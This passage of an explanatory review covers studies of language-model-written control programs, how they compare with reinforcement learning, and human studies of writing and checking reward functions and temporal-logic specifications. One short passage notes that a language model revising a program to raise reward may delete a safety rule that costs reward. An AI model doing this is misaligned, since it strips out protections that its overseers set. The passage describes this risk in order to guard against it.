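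The programs beat the model-free baselines, which learn without a model of the environment, on 15 of 16 online tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, where the QMIX algorithm won more often. Model-based methods also beat the programs on a few tasks. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains on experience simulated with that model, scored higher on both versions of BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task.

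In another StarCraft battle, the programs won every game and QMIX won 6% of them. One rule makes a ranged unit retreat if an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after the unit has fired. Another rule makes each close-range fighter rank visible enemies by health, shield and distance. Because all five fighters use the same ranking, they often attack the same enemy without communicating.

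On DoorKey, the key-and-door puzzle, the agent needed 1,789 steps to reach 80% success, and DreamerV3 needed 400,000. The agent's steps include a 100-game test, so the test games averaged fewer than 18 steps each. That left almost no steps for trial and error, so the program must have been nearly right from the start. The difference was far smaller on BipedalWalker, where the agent used 529,773 steps and PPO used 633,333. Writing the programs cost about $1 per task for the grid puzzles and $17 per StarCraft map.

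### Precise movement remains difficult

In a second set of tests, the agent could not run the environment and had to work from recordings and source code. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly random performance and 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Task group | Written programs | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
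| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Locomotion | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Dexterous manipulation with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The programs did best on tasks that a plan or a few rules mostly solve, and lost on tasks that depend on many precise, continuous adjustments. In one locomotion task, the agent chose a program because the program closely copied recorded actions in promising states. When Zhang and colleagues ran it, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

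These programs were also less readable than the StarCraft rules. One program for Hopper chose its actions by comparing the current state with 48,000 recorded examples. A person can follow the comparison code but can't review the program's behaviour by reading that many examples.

### The same agent without the source code

To find out how much the source code helped, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 online tasks with an agent that received only task descriptions and interface documents. Access to the code gave a higher average score on eight tasks, a lower one on three and the same on five.

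| Task | Model-free baseline | Agent without source code | Agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, four maps | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Grid puzzles, four tasks | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| LunarLander with wind | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| BipedalWalker | 209 | 236 | 296 |

The agent beat the model-free baselines on the same 15 tasks even without access to the simulator's code. Most of its advantage over reinforcement learning therefore came from its existing knowledge and its ability to test and revise programs, rather than from reading that code.

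Access to the source code mattered more when the agent could not experiment. On the Kitchen recordings with few complete successes, programs finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes when the agent had access to the code and in 3% when it did not. The recorded rewards showed that some job had been completed but not which one. The source code defined when the job for each object, such as the kettle or the microwave, counted as done, so the agent could sort the recordings by job.

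*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of robot manipulation, found a clearer benefit. It tested coding agents on 28 simulated tasks. Source code raised average success from 74% to 84% for Claude Code with Opus 5, and from 86% to 95% for Codex with GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the gain came from Codex knowing the exact goal. In one task, the robot had to sort cubes into bins. Without the source code, Codex inferred a rule from the order in which the cubes were listed. The rule worked for four cubes but always failed for twenty. With the code, its programs could read each cube's target bin, and success rose from 43% to 95%.

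Reading the code was not enough by itself. A non-agentic method that had the same model, budget and source code but could not choose its own experiments solved only 28% of cases. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of experiments, because Merler and colleagues also switched off the model's extended thinking in the non-agentic method. Source access also made many programs slower, because they called parts of the simulator while choosing actions. This raised the average decision time of Codex's programs from 1.3 to 50.4 milliseconds on tasks that could be solved both with and without source access.

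### What is left for the person to specify

In these studies, people supplied the reward or goal, the list of actions, the format of the observations and some general advice. They did not have to write a sketch or design a reward that leads the learner step by step. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards from StarCraft, QMIX won no games on any of the four maps, while the programs written by the language model still won every game on three maps and 56% on the fourth. The reward only had to define the task, because the language model already supplied some knowledge of how to do it.

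However, a goal alone doesn't specify the method. Merler and colleagues describe a task in which a robot should scoop small objects from one tray and pour them into another. All the agents skipped the scooping and moved the whole tray. In a task about sweeping cubes into a drawer, the best program picked the cubes up instead. Both solutions satisfy the stated goal, which should be enough for a person who only wants the objects moved, but someone who needs a sweeping motion has to add that to the specification.

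People can also influence the result by choosing what feedback the model receives. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared FunSearch, the kind of search that produced the maze program, with two other evolutionary searches on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad. With about 45 calls to GPT-4o, FunSearch and another method that gave the model little feedback on behaviour averaged rewards of 9 and 6. The third method, which also reported how the landings failed and gave hints about the task, averaged 67.

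A longer search with that method produced a 59-line program that succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO. Its average reward was lower (144 against 214) because its failures were more severe. The difference in success rate is weak evidence that the program is better, since Guo and colleagues scored programs on ten episodes at a time and reported only one long search. The stronger coding agent in the later study by Zhang and colleagues earned an average reward of about 290 on the same task.

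*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) shows why a single score can be poor feedback. In a game called Cleanup, ten players run the same program and collect apples, which grow only if some players give up reward to clean a river. If too few players clean, the apples run out early, and if too many do, the cleaners bear the whole loss. These two problems can produce the same average reward, even though they require opposite corrections.

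When the model also received measures of how equally the players shared the reward and how long the apples lasted, it wrote programs that adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group's reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75. Higher reward was still the only goal in the prompt, so the extra measures served as a diagnosis. The ranges overlapped across three runs per condition, but a second language model also showed a smaller gain.

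### A fault that 174 proofs did not reveal

Readable code should make faults easier to find, and the programs already described contain some small ones. The Flappy Bird program contains three tests of the bird's velocity that have no effect, because the bird does nothing either way. According to a comment in the Pong program, the paddle will hold the centre when there is no ball, but the code leaves it wherever it is.

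*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test, in which programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro control a simulated steel mill that rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes. An automatic audit checked 174 of the programs against 11 rules. The prover Z3 showed that every program obeyed three safety rules, such as never rolling the steel thinner than its target. Each audit typically took 0.05 seconds.

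The program with the highest reward nevertheless got stuck on five of 42 unfamiliar jobs. Its logic near the end of a job was roughly:

```
if remaining reduction <= largest reduction allowed:   finish in one pass
else:                                                  take off about a tenth of the thickness
```

In one job, the slab had to be reduced from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, just over the 3.4 mm limit for one pass. The program's first condition therefore failed by 0.000015 mm, and the program requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

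The stuck program broke none of the safety rules, because none of them required progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that they could have caught the failure with one more rule, requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill can remove it. Because the code was readable, the failure was easy to explain and the missing rule was easy to write. But the team found the failure by running the program on new jobs, after the proofs had passed.

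The rules also covered only the program's commands, not the mill's response. On 81 more ordinary jobs, the same program exceeded force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for a simple hand-written controller. An early version of the audit software wrongly reported violations in 22 programs and wrongly "proved" a property of 63 others.

### Changing a program after it is written

Adding a rule to a program can take only one line, such as the parcel robot's test for wet tiles. But if a language model keeps revising the program to increase reward, it may remove that line when following the rule reduces reward. The rule is safer in separate code that checks every action. The steel-mill system does this for some limits, correcting forbidden commands before they reach the simulator.

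Zhang and colleagues tested larger changes by giving a coding agent an existing program and a description of new conditions. The agent could edit the program once, without running it. When the DoorKey robot's view shrank from 7 × 7 to 5 × 5 cells, the original program failed every time, while the edited program always succeeded. Similar edits worked almost perfectly on the other grid puzzles.

The results in StarCraft were much less reliable. A program edited for ten marines against eleven won 94% of games, but those edited for five against six and 27 against 30 won 14% and 0%, respectively. In one case, where the units could see further than before, the old program won 98% of games and the edited one won 71%. An explicit rule is easy to change, but the effect of the change can be hard to predict when many units interact.

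A coding agent made all of these edits. None of the studies tested people on finding a fault or adding a rule, so they do not show how much the readable form helps a human reviewer.

### Simulators, named objects and familiar tasks

All of these methods rely on a simulator that can run many trials safely. A real parcel robot could not easily make 1,600 practice deliveries, and no source code describes exactly how its wheels slip. If an agent reads the source code of an inaccurate simulator, it can write a program that works better in the simulator than in the warehouse.

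The programs' inputs also make the problem easier. The Pong program receives the ball's position and velocity, and the manipulation programs receive the position and shape of every object. A robot with a camera would have to extract these facts from images, which is the same labelling problem that reward machines have.

The tasks may also have appeared in the models' training data. Pong, LunarLander and the grid puzzles are old public benchmarks, with many solutions online. The agent's first BipedalWalker program used a speed threshold of 0.29, the same value as in an example controller long included in that environment's public code. The agent may have started from that example, and withholding the source code would not prevent this if the model had learned the example in training.

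Merler and colleagues offer better evidence against pure recall. Most of their tasks come from a benchmark published in 2026, the logs record extensive testing and revision, and some of the successful strategies had not appeared in earlier work on the benchmark. However, they cannot rule out that the models saw the benchmark's code in training. A stricter test would use newly invented rules and withhold the source code, so that the agent would have to discover how the environment works from its own trials.

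## How well people write and read specifications

Reward functions, temporal logic and readable programs are only useful if people can state what they want and recognise when the statement is wrong. Researchers have tested these skills on small tasks, and even experts made many mistakes. The most promising aid so far is showing people examples of behaviour that a specification allows.

### Thirty practitioners and one grid world

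Most designers create their rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward. Most were PhD students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course covering it. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for an agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step.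 The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise specifies the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added other rewards to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Of these 16 faulty rewards, 11 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

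One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. This led to the following rewards:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The agent adds up rewards over time, so even a sensible-looking ranking can produce bad behavior. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the worst case in this participant's grid. On a good trip, the agent walks nine steps to the food at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each until it gets thirsty, and walks nine steps back at −1 each, for a total of about 3.7 in 28 steps. Staying at the water and drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat.

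Of the participants, 83% ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a check that could catch such errors. It compares a person's preferences between whole patterns of behaviour with those the reward implies. For example, a reward might favour an agent that only drinks over one that also eats, which few people would prefer. The check can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they want.

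### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same grid with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With one function, agents were fed for an average of about 12,600 of 400,000 training steps at 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8.

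The human study had a similar result. In it, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward kept the agent fed for 138,092 steps with the DDQN algorithm, compared with 1,031 for their final choice.

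Booth and colleagues call this overfitting to an algorithm, but they did not check whether the final rewards did better with the participants' own algorithms and settings. Some of the 15 may just have chosen bad rewards. The study also covered only one task.

### Writing a formula and describing one

Temporal logic avoids the problem of choosing numbers, but people often write the wrong formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to translate between English and linear temporal logic (LTL). Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) later surveyed other groups. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

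| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| US students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| UK students, 2023* | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024* | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on temporal logic, 2023* | 20% | 34% |
| US students in an embedded-systems course, before a lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

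*These surveys were mainly about a version of LTL for runs that end.

Writing was harder than describing in every group, although the groups' scores are not directly comparable because they answered different questions. In the 2022 study, the most common writing error was leaving out "always". For the parcel robot, someone might write ¬wet instead of □¬wet. The shorter formula only requires the robot to be dry at the first step.

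People also misread "until". Take the formula

dry U at B.

The formula means that the robot must stay dry at every step before it reaches B, and that it must reach B at some point. About half the students in the 2021 survey, and nine of 11 students in a later round of interviews, mistakenly thought that the second part need not happen. On that reading, a robot that stays dry but never reaches B would satisfy the formula.

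Others believed that the first condition in an "until" statement has to stop holding when the second begins, so the robot would have to get wet on arrival. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Eventually, Understanding* that this belief comes from English, where "the motor is on until the robot reaches its destination" implies that the motor then goes off. The logical operator allows the motor to stay on.

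Experts made a subtler mistake with the instruction "the red light is on in exactly one state". Several people wrote

◇(red ∧ ○□¬red),

which means that at some point the light is on and from the next step it is off for ever. But the light could flash ten times and then stay off, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash. A correct formula is

¬red U (red ∧ ○□¬red),

which also keeps the light off before that moment. Fifteen students and at least two formal-methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a robotics paper.

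### Judging what a formula permits

Before approving a formula for a robot, a reader who can describe it correctly must still work out whether any behaviour that satisfies it would be unacceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), using signal temporal logic (STL), which can express time windows and numerical limits.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 game positions in which a robot had to capture a flag on a grid, together with a specification of the robot's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They received extra pay for correct answers.

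Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were right more often than wrong on valid specifications but wrong more often than right on those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan.

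The parcel errand shows why this is risky. Someone who reads ◇(at A ∧ ◇ at B) can easily imagine the robot fetching the parcel and delivering it along a dry route. That run satisfies the formula, but so does a run through a puddle. One good run does not show that a specification is safe, because a single bad run that satisfies it makes it unsafe.

People who knew formal methods scored higher on average, but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty.

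### Training people to look for failures

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried making people explore the possible behaviours before answering. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game with only two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked whether each route met the specification.

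| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. With 45 people in the main comparison, the study could have missed a modest benefit. People could also approve a faulty specification after finding three routes that happened to win, without having to look for a failure.

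Ordinary teaching has not had a clear effect in these surveys either. In the embedded-systems course, the share of wrong written formulas fell only from 66% to 63% after a lecture, although the second set of questions was harder. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that offers more targeted practice by estimating which misconceptions a student has and choosing questions accordingly. It creates wrong answers by rewriting the correct formula as someone with a particular misconception would.

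### Letting a language model write the formula

A person who cannot write LTL can describe the task in English and ask a language model to translate it. How well this works depends heavily on the model and the test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised system that produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its outputs had the intended meaning. General-purpose models scored between 7% and 15% on the same test, but these were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

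Software also checked that the specialised system's formulas could be satisfied and were not trivially true, and 86.2% of the outputs passed every check. At least 58% of all outputs were therefore wrong formulas that the checks did not catch.

More recent models do much better on some tests. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models given only a few examples in the prompt got most requirements right or nearly right. Their remaining errors would be easy to miss. For a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while others listen, they often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. For another requirement, they often reversed the "if … then". If a robot may enter the depot only when it carries a parcel, the correct formula is □(in depot → carrying). The reversed formula, □(carrying → in depot), forbids the robot from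 carrying a parcel outside the depot.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that translation succeeds less often as the formula gets larger, its temporal operators are more deeply nested, or its automaton needs more states. The length of the English text predicted success less consistently. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when a system also has to link the words to objects and events in a particular environment. For the parcel errand, a translator has to identify which location "the depot" refers to, as well as how to write "eventually".

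### Choosing between example runs

Showing users a translated formula and asking "Is this what you meant?" invites the approval bias that Siu and colleagues found. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, ask users about concrete behaviour instead. Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas and finds runs that some of them accept and others reject. The user then accepts or rejects each run.

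Take the two formulas for a red light that is on exactly once. PICK could show these runs:

- on, then off for ever
- on, off, on, then off for ever

Both formulas accept the first run, but only the faulty one accepts the second. A user who rejects the second run votes against the faulty formula without reading it. PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it, and selects one only if it has at least one vote in favour. If no candidate remains, the user learns that the translations were wrong or that their answers were inconsistent.

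The limit of two votes came from early trials with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. When one vote was enough to remove a candidate, many participants eliminated every candidate. Even a method that uses concrete examples therefore needs to allow for some human error.

In a study of linear temporal logic (LTL), people with almost no knowledge of the logic classified a median of 8 runs to choose among three candidate formulas, 10 to choose among seven and 13 to choose among nine. Prasad and colleagues report that PICK enabled novices to match trained participants. But trained people also make many mistakes with LTL, so matching them does not make the result reliable. The candidates came from answers people gave in the earlier surveys, and candidates written by a language model may contain different mistakes.

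PICK can also miss an omission that all the candidates share. If every formula for the parcel errand leaves out the wet floor, the runs that distinguish the formulas might not include any water.

### Programs and stand-in readers

Researchers often call programmatic policies interpretable but have rarely measured whether people understand them. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) reports no known systematic evaluation, probably because one would be costly and require participants who can program. The 2026 studies of control programs did not provide one either.

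The 2023 paper proposes a cheaper measure called LINT. One language model describes a program in English, and another tries to rebuild the program from the description. The score is the similarity between the original and the rebuilt version. The paper tested LINT on programs rewritten to be confusing, assuming that these are harder to interpret, and found that they scored lower.

That result shows that LINT can detect confusing code, but not that people can predict what a high-scoring program will do. For example, a second model could rebuild the steel-mill controller's short "if … else" rule from an accurate description, but neither the description nor the code makes it obvious that the controller will get stuck.

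The closest human evidence comes from the STL study by Siu and colleagues, where showing specifications as decision trees did not make people better at judging them. Those trees described which plans were allowed, whereas a tree from a method like VIPER chooses the robot's next action, so the result may not apply to trees that act as policies. A direct test would give people the same policy as a program, an English description or a set of example runs, and ask them to predict its behaviour in new situations. It should include many faulty policies, since people in the STL study did worst on specifications that allowed the robot to lose.
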